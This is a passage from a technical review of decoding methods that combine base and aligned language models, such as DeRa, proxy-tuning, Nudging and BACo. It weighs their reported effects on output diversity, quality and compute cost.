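where *Z*(*x*) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals $\pi^*_\beta$. In words, the ideal aligned model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

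Now suppose the developers wish they had trained with a different price, β/λ. With λ = 0.5 the price doubles and the model stays closer to the reference. The formula becomes

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\left(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The reward may be unknown, but the model already trained at price β reveals it. Rearranging the earlier formula gives $e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = Z(x)\,\pi^*_\beta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Since *Z*(*x*) is the same for all answers, it disappears in the rescaling, which leaves

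$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*_\beta(y|x)^{\lambda}$$

This is a geometric average of the reference model and the aligned one. In theory, one aligned model and its reference are enough to reproduce the result of training at any other regularization strength. λ can also exceed 1, which corresponds to training with weaker regularization than the original.

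### Whole answers and single tokens

The proof concerns probabilities of whole answers. Sampling from that distribution directly would require a sum over every possible answer, so DeRa applies the same average to each next token:

$$P(\cdot) = \text{softmax}\left[\lambda\,h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

where the *h* are the two models' logits. This is only an approximation, because rescaling at every step ignores whether the models will agree later. For example, suppose both models start an answer with X half the time and with Y half the time. After X, both continue in the same way. After Y there are two continuations, which the reference model gives 90% and 10% and the aligned model 10% and 90%. At λ = 0.5, averaging whole answers leaves X at 0.5 but reduces Y to 0.3, because neither continuation of Y is likely under both models. After rescaling, X has 62.5%.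 Averaging token by token starts with X only 50% of the time, since the models' disagreement has not yet appeared.

Chan and colleagues show that multiplying probabilities token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole sentences. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who are both. They scored 200 completions with each method. Multiplying whole-sentence probabilities favoured "Carl Sagan", while multiplying token by token gave relatively more weight to "a great guy", which starts with a word that is likely after either opening. As a check, they also asked directly for a favourite "physicist and author". The result had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-sentence scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores.

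A base model and its aligned version agree on most tokens, so the error may be smaller for them than for two different questions. Chan and colleagues reduce the error with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which takes more computation because it extends several partial answers at once (ten in their main tests). The method gives each partial answer a weight that corrects for the step-by-step rescaling, and regularly replaces low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. With geometric averaging, closer approximations mostly came with higher accuracy on tasks such as word sorting. Chan and colleagues combined instruction-tuned models or prompts and did not test whether the correction increases diversity.

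To sample from an arithmetic average of the models' distributions over whole answers, a program only has to choose a model once per answer instead of once per token. At λ = 0.5, half the answers come from each model, and their average quality is exactly halfway between the two models' averages. Chan and colleagues prove the equivalent for accuracy, so this kind of mixture can never be more accurate than the better model, although a geometric average can.

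### Which model is the reference

In DeRa's derivation, the reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because preference training starts there. Moving λ from 1 to 0 therefore undoes preference training and reinforcement learning but doesn't restore the diversity lost during SFT. In the Olmo 3 Think models, SFT accounted for nearly all of the diversity loss.

Liu and colleagues note that a pretrained model can also serve as the reference, and suggest pairing the published base and instruct versions of models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The algebra still works because any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward relative to the model it came from, a known theorem that Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) restate in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. The theorem is true almost by definition, since the reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between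 the two models' probabilities. With a base model as the reference, that reward covers everything the model learned in post-training, including the chat format and when to stop. An intermediate λ therefore weakens all of this at once, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the result is a good assistant.

### How well DeRa matches retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training models at several strengths and comparing them with DeRa's mixtures. None of the tests measured diversity.

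The first experiment used an artificial task for T5-small, a small text model trained to summarise news. The reward was 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards across the range of λ and produced similar length distributions. Both produced worse summaries as the length reward rose.

A harder test used the larger T5-Large and posts from Reddit. The original model had β = 0.1, and Liu and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's results indicated that some values of λ above 1 would beat the original model, and retraining confirmed this. However, when the team checked how often each model assigned the higher probability to the better of two human-rated summaries, DeRa and the retrained models were close at low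 λ but differed more as λ rose.

Finally, they applied DeRa to Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, at eleven values of λ from 0 to 2. On MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, the model did best near λ = 1 and only slightly worse at 0.5. This suggested to them that training had been stronger than necessary, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2, the setting that λ = 0.5 approximates. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original, and recovered most of the mathematical ability that preference training had removed.

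| Zephyr-7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 36.5 | 43.6 | 59.8 |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 12.7 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |

*Scores reported by Liu and colleagues.*

These scores come from the retrained model, so they show that DeRa can find a good training strength, not that the mixture itself would do as well.

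Going far beyond λ = 1 damages the text. When asked to turn lists of arguments into prose, PaLM 2 made up extra points at low λ and kept to the given ones at λ = 2, but by λ = 5 it copied the list word for word and produced garbled fragments. Zephyr's refusal of a harmful request also lost coherence at λ = 10.

The evidence for images is more precise. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) extended the method to diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They trained Stable Diffusion XL at six strengths and used each version to imitate those closer to the reference. Over 15 such pairs, the average error on PickScore, a measure of how much people like an image, was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. Interpolating between two models therefore worked well for images, but this does not show that it would work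 as well for text.

### Conformative decoding

Peeperkorn and colleagues use geometric averaging specifically to restore diversity. Their method, *conformative decoding*, first applies nucleus sampling at 95% to the instruct model's distribution. For the tokens that remain, it then calculates

$$\text{score}(i) = \lambda \log P_{\text{aligned}}(i) + (1-\lambda)\log P_{\text{base}}(i)$$

and applies the softmax. All other tokens get a probability of zero. (The paper calls the weight γ and says that raising it would increase diversity, but its formula gives γ to the instruct model, which implies the opposite. At the only value tested, 0.5, this makes no difference.)

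In early trials, averaging the probabilities before cutting unlikely tokens increased diversity more than cutting first, but it often led to poor text. Cutting first restricts the average to tokens that are plausible under the instruct model, so the base model adds variety only where more than one such token remains.

Cutting before averaging can leave the base model with no influence. In the four-token example, the aligned model gives A a probability of 97%, so a 95% cut leaves only A. Averaging first and cutting afterwards would have kept A, B and C and removed only the nonsense token. Conformative decoding therefore has the least effect where alignment has narrowed the choice most, which often happens at the start of an answer. Peeperkorn and colleagues warn against making the cut too strict.

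They tested the method on the story task they had used to measure the loss of diversity, this time with five instruct models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They compared it with ordinary nucleus sampling from the same instruct model, also at 95% and *T* = 1. Both models in a pair were given the same human-written opening to each story.

For four of the five models, diversity per prompt rose significantly on all three measures: the Vendi Score on wording, the Vendi Score on meaning, and an entropy measure based on text embeddings. Quality, measured by precision (the share of stories that resemble human ones), stayed level or rose slightly. The paper calls the improvements modest.

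Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. None of the three measures rose significantly, and variety of wording fell significantly. Across all prompts together, however, its stories covered more of the range of human stories than before. Peeperkorn and colleagues point out that this model had lost the least diversity in alignment, and suggest that the method mainly helps models that have lost a lot. That would explain a small gain but not the drop in variety of wording. Geometric averaging may have caused the drop, because it favours tokens on which the two models agree and can narrow the distribution when they prefer different ones, but nobody has tested this.

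The experiment shows that the base model can add some variety without visibly lowering quality. The instruct model ran at only one setting, so the experiment does not show that adding the base model works better than raising the temperature or loosening the truncation. People also did not rate the stories.

Wang and colleagues compared their switching method with several others, including averaging the two models' next-token distributions and, separately, taking half the answers from each model. The better of these two baselines held 1.5% of the common frontier on average, against 39.0% for the aligned model at varying temperatures and 32.7% for switching. That low share is hard to reconcile with the large area that random switching covered on NoveltyBench. Wang and colleagues report no Coverage for the averaging baselines, perhaps because they tested them at only one setting. A single setting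 can rarely hold much of a frontier, so averaging has probably not yet had a full test.

### The cost of running two models, and ways to reduce it

Geometric averaging needs both models' logits for every token, so it can't be done by picking one model at random. Liu and colleagues report that it takes twice the time and memory of ordinary generation, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025), a later paper on the same method, gives the same figure. Conformative decoding took Peeperkorn and colleagues an estimated 18 to 24 hours of processor time per run, compared with 7 to 18 hours for their single-model runs.

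A second graphics processor adds little or no speed. When Fu and colleagues put their two Qwen models on separate processors, speed rose only from 32.7 to 34.6 tokens a second, because the processors had to exchange data after every token. On the RTX 3090, a consumer card with slower connections, two cards were slower than one card running the models in turn.

Liu and colleagues advise using DeRa to find a good λ and then retraining once at that strength. They also tried averaging the models' weights, which took less compute but worked less well. Zhu and colleagues found a form of retraining that needs less compute, in which a single model learns to reproduce the averaged distribution. They started from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, a reference model and one that 3,800 processor hours of reinforcement learning had made more accurate and briefer. After only 200 training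 steps with λ = 0.5, their model solved 38.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30.0% for the reference and 37.5% for the reinforcement-learning model. Its answers were of intermediate length. Running it takes no more compute than running one ordinary model, but λ is fixed once training ends.

To keep λ adjustable, Zhu and colleagues also built a single network that serves as both models. They copy the network's lowest layer, place the copy below the original and train only the copy. Each prompt passes through the network twice, once with the extra layer and once without, and the program averages the two sets of logits. This avoids most of the memory that a second set of weights would need, but the stored intermediate results still double in size and generation is slower.

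Their experiments also tested DeRa itself at λ = 2, using SFT models as the reference and DPO models as the aligned models. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts, this raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 45.5% to 58.0% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 26.2% to 36.3%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 15.6% to 9.9%. The two larger models thus gave their best answers at a setting beyond the aligned model, in the opposite direction from the one that restores diversity.

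## Proxy-tuning: applying a small model's alignment to a large base model

Geometric averaging normally pairs a base model with its own aligned version, so both are the same size. *Proxy-tuning* replaces the large aligned model with two small models, one base and one aligned, and adds the difference between their logits to the large base model's logits. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* for cases where training the large model costs too much, or where its owner shares its logits but not its weights. It could also reduce the compute needed to run an adjustable mixture. Averaging two 70B models means running 140 billion parameters, while one 70B model and two 7B models total 84 billion.

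### The formula

At each step, all three models read the text so far. The aligned model gets the prompt in its chat template and the two base models get it as plain text. The next-token distribution is

$$P(\cdot) = \text{softmax}\left[h_{\text{large base}} + \lambda\,(h_{\text{small aligned}} - h_{\text{small base}})\right]$$

where the *h* are logits. Liu, Han and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main tests. The formula comes from *DExperts* (2021), which used it to steer text away from toxicity or towards a chosen sentiment. In terms of probabilities, it multiplies each token's probability under the large base model by the ratio of its probabilities under the two small models, raised to the power λ, and rescales the results.

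Here is an invented example with three possible answers to "Name a colour":

| Token | Small base | Small aligned | Ratio | Large base | Result, λ = 1 | Result, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 30% | 64.9% | 48.0% |
| Green | 25% | 15% | 0.6 | 30% | 24.3% | 29.4% |
| Red | 25% | 5% | 0.2 | 40% | 10.8% | 22.6% |

At λ = 1, the products are 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 for Blue, 0.18 for Green and 0.08 for Red. Dividing each by their sum, 0.74, gives the combined probabilities.

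If the large base model is the same model as the small one, the logits become

$$h_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(h_{\text{aligned}} - h_{\text{base}}) = (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,h_{\text{aligned}}$$

which is the geometric average, with λ as the mixing weight. With models of different sizes, λ = 0 still gives the large base model, but λ = 1 gives only an estimate of what aligning that model would have produced. Lowering λ should bring back the large base model's variety at some cost in instruction-following.

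### Results on Llama 2

The original tests used Llama 2, a 2023 model family from Meta with base and chat versions at 7B, 13B and 70B. The 7B base and chat models steered the 13B and 70B base models. Liu, Han and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a large base model and its own chat version proxy-tuning closes. For example, on AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 open-ended instructions, GPT-4 preferred the 70B base model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 3.7% of the time. Proxy-tuning raised this to 88.0%, against 90.4% for the 70B chat model, closing 97% of the gap.

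The 7B chat model is already good at some of these tasks, so the table also gives the share of the gap that it closes by itself.

| Test | 13B, proxy-tuned | 13B gap, 7B chat alone | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B gap, 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 95% | 94% | 97% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 77% | 64% | 53% | 32% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 82% | 75% | 65% | 52% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 105% | 103% | 121% | 107% |

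*Share of the gap between the large base model and its chat version, calculated from the scores of Liu, Han and colleagues.*

With a toxicity test included, the paper reports averages of 91.1% at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the 7B chat model alone averages about 87% and 76% on the same five tests. The large base model helps most with mathematics. On open-ended instructions at 13B, it raises the win rate only from the small chat model's 82.5% to 83.4%.

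Proxy-tuning beat direct alignment on written TruthfulQA answers. At 70B, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the directly aligned chat model's. The paper suggests that changing a model's weights can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact.

Proxy-tuning can also transfer strict output formats. In a separate experiment, the team trained a 7B model on mathematics solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs. The proxy-tuned 13B and 70B models followed this convention in at least 99.7% of their answers, although only the 7B model had been trained on it.

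Proxy-tuning changed the most likely next token at 17.3% of positions on AlpacaFarm, most often near the start of an answer. Applying it only to the first few tokens worked poorly, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly. Because the three models ran in turn, generation took about 1.5 times as long as with the chat model at 70B and 2.4 times as long at 13B.

### Emulated fine-tuning

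Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the same formula from the theory behind geometric averaging in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. The ratio of an aligned model's probabilities to its base model's reflects the reward used in alignment. Multiplying a large base model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio therefore approximates training the large model on the small model's reward. A large model trained on the same data might learn a somewhat different reward, and applying the formula token by token adds the same error as in DeRa.

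They call their method *emulated fine-tuning*. It also works in reverse, by adding a large model's alignment to a small base model. They tested both directions on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, with 256 prompts from each of two collections and GPT-4 as the judge. Adding a small model's alignment to a large base model gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that comes from replacing the small aligned model with the large aligned model. The reverse combination mostly improved helpfulness. The large base model seems to supply facts, while the added alignment seems to determine how helpful an answer is.

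Mitchell and colleagues also blended logit differences from two 7B models, one trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Changing the relative weight of each difference moved the output smoothly between the two behaviours. Using a 70B base model improved the whole trade-off curve.

The small model estimates rare tokens badly, so the large base model may give a token a far higher probability than the small one does, and the formula then boosts that token too much. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues tried leaving the small aligned model's probabilities uncorrected for tokens outside its top 95%. Factual errors per prompt barely changed (0.289, against 0.300 without the safeguard), and a stricter cut at 90% increased them to 0.352.

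### Newer models and different vocabularies

Later tests mostly used proxy-tuning to transfer reasoning ability. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, steering the 32B base model with a 1.5B pair closed 40% of the gap to a 32B model trained the same way. A 7B pair closed 82% and a 14B pair 95%. A mismatched prompt also put the 1.5B pair at a disadvantage, but the trend suggests that the method works best when the small models are not very small.

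In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5-32B with a pair of 1.5B models, one of which was trained to write long chains of reasoning. The 32B model's average score on six tests of mathematics, science and code rose by a relative 21.5%. This closed 45% of the gap to one directly trained 32B model and 30% of the gap to a stronger one. In some failures, the steered model repeated the same derivation until it reached its length limit. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) includes proxy-tuning as a baseline on models such as Qwen3-14B, but reports only accuracy over 11 datasets.

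Like other ways of blending logits, the formula only works if the models share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by making every model predict the next byte (for English text, usually one character). The method finds all the valid token sequences that could cover the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next and adds up their probabilities. For example, after "Bos", a token that completes "Boston" counts towards "t", and one that completes "Boss" counts towards "s". All the models' predictions then cover the same few hundred options. Generation takes more steps because an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

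With this method, they steered Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1B models from the OLMo 2 family.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Proxy-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions, win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

*Scores in percent, from Hayase and colleagues.*

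On mathematics and knowledge, the combination did much better than either model alone. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the 1B model.

### What happens to diversity

No published study seems to have sampled a proxy-tuned model repeatedly on open-ended prompts and measured how much the answers differ, at any value of λ, so the method's trade-off between diversity and quality is unmeasured. A few papers varied λ but measured other outcomes. On TruthfulQA, Liu, Han and colleagues found that answers became steadily more truthful as λ rose from 0.2 to 2, while the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that stronger steering makes the model decline more questions. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues tried five values from 0.5 to 1.5 on competition mathematics and found that accuracy was highest at 1.

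The closest test of diversity is the pass@k experiment in *RAST*. On the 2024 AIME competition, the 32B model steered by a 14B pair got 18.3% of its individual answers right, compared with 27.6% for the directly trained 32B model. Yet Ouyang and colleagues report that, with repeated attempts, the steered model matched or beat the directly trained one on all six mathematics tests. It solved at least as many AIME problems with fewer correct answers, so those answers must have been spread more widely across problems, which is evidence of variety.

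However, this may not carry over to ordinary chat models. The small models in *RAST* came from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. That kind of training left diversity almost intact in Karouzos and colleagues' tests on Olmo 3, so the small models may have had little loss of diversity to pass on to the large one.

Two other repeated-sampling results are harder to interpret, because differences in accuracy could explain them without any difference in variety. Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B model specialised in Python to steer the 70B Llama 2 base model on short programming problems. The steered model's pass@10 was 70.7%, close to the small specialist's 68.9% and far below the 89.2% of a directly trained 70B model. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues found that their steered model solved more problems with four attempts than the unsteered one did with 16.

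Proxy-tuning may give more diversity than aligning the large model directly. The large base model contributes its own alternatives, so in the colour example Red ends up at 10.8%, compared with 5% in the small aligned model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* found that larger instruct models were mostly less varied than smaller ones, so applying a small model's logit difference may narrow the output less than direct alignment would. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that combining the knowledge of several models also widens the search for solutions.

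But small aligned models can also give a very narrow range of answers. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared a 3B instruct model with its base on 120 prompts. The median score on the paper's measure of answer concentration was 0.97 for the instruct model and 0.38 for the base model. Proxy-tuning passes this concentration to the large model through the logit difference. In the earlier example of cities to visit, alignment multiplied the odds of Boston over Chicago by 94. If a large base model gave the two cities equal probability, proxy-tuning would make it choose Boston 94 times as often as Chicago at λ = 1, and about 10 times as often at λ = 0.5.

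This matters most at the start of the answer, where Yang and colleagues found the strongest narrowing and where proxy-tuning changes the most tokens. On TruthfulQA, the words proxy-tuning promoted most included "Here" and "While", typically in stock phrases such as "Here are some of" and "While some people may".

Mitchell and colleagues also found that the combined distribution stays close to the small aligned model's at most tokens and differs sharply at only a few. They used this to speed up generation by having the small aligned model draft several tokens, which the other models then score in parallel. The program keeps the draft up to the first rejected token. This made sampling nearly 2.5 times as fast, a speedup that depends on the two distributions rarely differing much.

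The large base model can make the combined distribution narrower than the small aligned model's. At λ = 1, the formula is equivalent to adding the difference between the two base models' logits to the small aligned model's logits. If the large base model in the colour example gave Blue 70%, Green 20% and Red 10%, the combination would give Blue 89%, up from 80% in the small aligned model. Larger models often predict text more confidently, so this narrowing may be common.

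At λ = 1, a proxy-tuned chat model will therefore probably begin its answers about as narrowly as the small aligned model, but with more variety later in facts and details. Lower values of λ should make both the openings and the later content more varied, but nobody knows how much they would weaken instruction-following. Finding out would require sampling several answers per prompt at a range of λ values and comparing them with the directly aligned large model's answers at a range of temperatures.

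## Switching between the two models token by token

A program can choose one of the two models to generate each token, instead of blending their probabilities. The rule that makes this choice is called the *router*. Ideally, the base model would generate the words where variety is welcome, such as the name of a city, and the aligned model would generate the words that keep the answer coherent. The two models would generate the same token most of the time, so only a small share of the router's choices affect the answer.

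### Where the two models disagree

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared the next-token predictions of base and aligned models. The two models had the same top token at most positions, and the aligned model's top token was usually among the base model's five most likely. The differences were mainly in style, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers, and mattered most early in an answer.

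Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, found that the disagreements can be predicted from the base model's uncertainty. They had aligned models answer questions and counted a position as affected by alignment if the base version ranked the aligned model's top token fourth or lower. Most of these positions were ones where the base model was unsure. With Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, the base model gave its own top token a probability below 50% at 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the affected ones.

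How much the base and aligned models agree depends on how the aligned model was trained. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to reason, SimpleRL and DAPO. SimpleRL's next-token distributions were almost identical to the base model's at over 98% of positions. For DAPO, whose training restricts changes less, the figure was over 83%. SFT changed many more positions. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found much smaller changes from reinforcement learning than from SFT. Chat models usually go through SFT, so they probably agree with their base models less than SimpleRL does.

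The Qwen team then tested whether the few changed positions account for the gains from reinforcement learning. One model wrote answers to problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and the other supplied the token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount.

| Main writer | Tokens supplied by | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
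| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

*Results on AIME 2024, from* Sparse but Critical.

A few dozen tokens from SimpleRL were enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy, and a similar number of base tokens eliminated SimpleRL's advantage. Most of the base tokens looked reasonable in context but still led to errors in the reasoning. A small share of base tokens can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on long derivations. They should do less harm on open-ended questions, where many continuations are acceptable.

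### Nudging: a few aligned words in base text

Fei and colleagues used these findings to make a large base model follow instructions with help from a small aligned model. In their method, called *Nudging*, the base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold γ. The small model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. At each of these points, the small model also generates a few tokens ahead. If it reaches the end of the answer, the program adds its text and stops.

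With γ at 0.3 or 0.4, the aligned model typically wrote about 10% of the tokens. Many of these were opening or connecting words, such as "Great" or "Here", while the base model supplied most of the facts and reasoning.

| Model | Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | OLMo (7B and 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small aligned | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Large aligned | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |
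| Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |

*Average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, from Fei and colleagues.*

Base models score low partly because they don't answer in the requested way, which a few words from an aligned model can correct. The largest gain came on a puzzle that asks for the last letter of each word in a list. Alone, the base Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7% of these puzzles and the aligned 2B model solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86%. In further tests with Gemma 2, a larger base model helped substantially, while a larger aligned model added little.

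Nudging also scored about 5 to 10 points higher than proxy-tuning in each model family, on a smaller sample of the same tests. The two models can come from different families because they exchange whole words. For example, nudging Gemma 2 27B with Llama 2 7B Chat raised its GSM8K score from 6.7% to 65.3%, well above the 48.5% that Llama 2 70B Chat scored.

Fei and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their experiments do not measure diversity. The experiments also do not show whether a few inserted words are enough for complex instructions with several parts.

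### BACo: base words where the base model is unsure

Wang and colleagues adapted the idea to increase diversity. They call their method *BACo*, short for Base-Aligned Model Collaboration. For each token, it samples from

$$P(y_t) = (1-\lambda_t)\,P_{\text{base}}(y_t) + \lambda_t\,P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t), \qquad \lambda_t \in \{0, 1\}$$

This is the arithmetic average with a mixing weight that the router sets to 0 or 1 at each step. The main routers use four simple rules, alone or in combination:

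| Rule | Who writes the next word |
|---|---|
| Probability | The base model if its top token has a probability below γ, otherwise the aligned model |
| Entropy | The base model if the entropy of its distribution is above γ, otherwise the aligned model |
| Punctuation | The aligned model if its top token is punctuation or formatting, such as a line break |
| Function words | The aligned model if its top token is a word such as "and" or "if" |

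BACo's probability rule is the reverse of Nudging's. When the base model is unsure of the next word, BACo lets the base model choose it, whereas Nudging uses the aligned model. When the base model is confident, the two models usually agree, so the choice between them matters little. Most of the words they disagree on therefore come from the aligned model in Nudging, which helps with following instructions, and from the base model in BACo, which adds variety.

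This makes BACo riskier, because a base model may be unsure how to answer at all, not just which good answer to give. Wang and colleagues added three safeguards. The aligned model always writes the first token. The router can switch only between words, so the same model finishes any word that takes several tokens. An answer can end only when the end marker is the aligned model's top choice.

### One sentence through the router

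The best router in the tests applies the punctuation rule first and the probability rule if the next token is not punctuation. In this invented example, the user asks for a city to visit, and γ is 0.5:

| Aligned model's top token | Probability of base model's top token | Writer | Text written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | not needed | Aligned (first token) | Visit |
| Boston | 40% | Base (below 50%) | Chicago |
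| , | 45% | Aligned (punctuation) | , |
| which | 70% | Aligned (above 50%) | which |
| has | 80% | Aligned (above 50%) | has |
| excellent | 10% | Base (below 50%) | great |
| museums | 15% | Base (below 50%) | music |
| . | 60% | Aligned (punctuation) | . |

The choice of city matters most. In the earlier example, the base model picks Chicago 35% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the aligned model. The threshold controls which model makes this choice. At γ = 0.3, the base model's 40% probability for Boston would count as confident, so the aligned model would choose and nearly always write "Boston". At γ = 0.9, the base model would also write "which" and "has".

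The punctuation rule may help because line breaks and other formatting often determine what kind of text follows. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the base model answers the question, starts a new line and then invents another instruction to answer.

The paper's examples also show the gain in variety. Asked to "Name one reputed job", the aligned Llama 3 8B answered "data scientist" seven times out of ten and "pilot" the other three. BACo's answers included doctor, teacher, policeman, art conservator and cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. But some were broken, such as one that ended with "Click here for more information".

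### Results on open-ended prompts

Wang and colleagues tested BACo on NoveltyBench, on WildChat conversations and on Narrative-Discourse, where the model completes a film plot from its opening. They mainly paired Llama-3-8B with its Instruct version, and also tested an Olmo 2 7B pair on NoveltyBench. Each method gave ten answers per prompt, and the scores average over 11 measures of diversity and two of quality.

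The baselines included Nudging, the averaging methods, the two models at varying temperatures, and methods that used only the aligned model. One of these last methods paraphrased the prompt before each answer, and another showed the model its earlier answers and asked for a new one.

| Method | Coverage | Dominance | Coverage, meaning only | Dominance, meaning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, varying temperature | 0.098 | 14.3% | 0.098 | 16.0% |
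| Aligned, varying temperature | 0.186 | 39.0% | 0.104 | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.6% | 0.247 | 9.9% |
| BACo | 0.403 | 32.7% | 0.360 | 40.5% |

*Averages over the three datasets for the Llama 3 pair, from Wang and colleagues. The last two columns leave out measures of wording.*

BACo has by far the largest Coverage (the area under the trade-off curve), but the aligned model has higher Dominance (the share of the common frontier). Wang and colleagues attribute the aligned model's higher Dominance to the varied wording of the low-quality text it produces at high temperatures. BACo leads on Dominance when only diversity of meaning is measured.

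The explanation does not work for film plots, where the aligned model also leads on meaning, with a Dominance of 41.2% against 28.1% for the base model and 24.2% for BACo. BACo's overall Dominance is higher than the aligned model's only on NoveltyBench (39.9% against 28.6%), where most answers are short. It is slightly lower on WildChat (38.0% against 44.1%) and much lower on film plots (20.3% against 44.4%).

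Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary diversity measures cannot capture the structure of a long story. They therefore also compared where five turning points occurred in each plot and how emotional intensity changed over the story. On both measures, BACo's stories varied more than the aligned model's at similar quality. They measured quality by perplexity under the aligned model, which is a weak indicator of whether a plot makes sense.

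### What the headline figure means

The paper's summary reports a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality for the best router, and the introduction reports 19.0% for random switching. Both figures match differences in Coverage scores. The best router scored 0.474 on NoveltyBench and random switching scored 0.451, and subtracting 0.261 from each gives 0.213 and 0.190.

But 0.261 is Nudging's average over all three datasets. Its score on NoveltyBench alone is 0.176. If this is how Wang and colleagues got their figures, they compared results on one dataset with a baseline averaged over three. In a consistent comparison, BACo leads the best baseline by 0.142 across all three datasets, or by 0.274 on NoveltyBench. However it was calculated, the 21.3% figure refers to an area on a chart, and doesn't mean that answers are 21.3% more varied or better.

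### How much the router matters

Random switching already did well on NoveltyBench, and most of the designed routers did no better:

| Router | Coverage | Coverage, meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, then probability | 0.474 | 0.452 |
| Random | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| Punctuation, then entropy | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| Function words, then probability | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| Probability | 0.415 | 0.397 |
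| Function words | 0.401 | 0.382 |
| Language model as judge | 0.278 | 0.254 |

*Results on NoveltyBench, from Wang and colleagues.*

Only one designed router has a larger overall Coverage than random switching. Both routers with the punctuation rule score higher than random switching on diversity of meaning, while the router with only the probability rule scores slightly lower. This suggests that having the aligned model generate punctuation and formatting matters more than finding the points where the base model's predictions are uncertain. The best router's advantage may also be partly due to chance, because Wang and colleagues selected it from several routers on the same benchmark.

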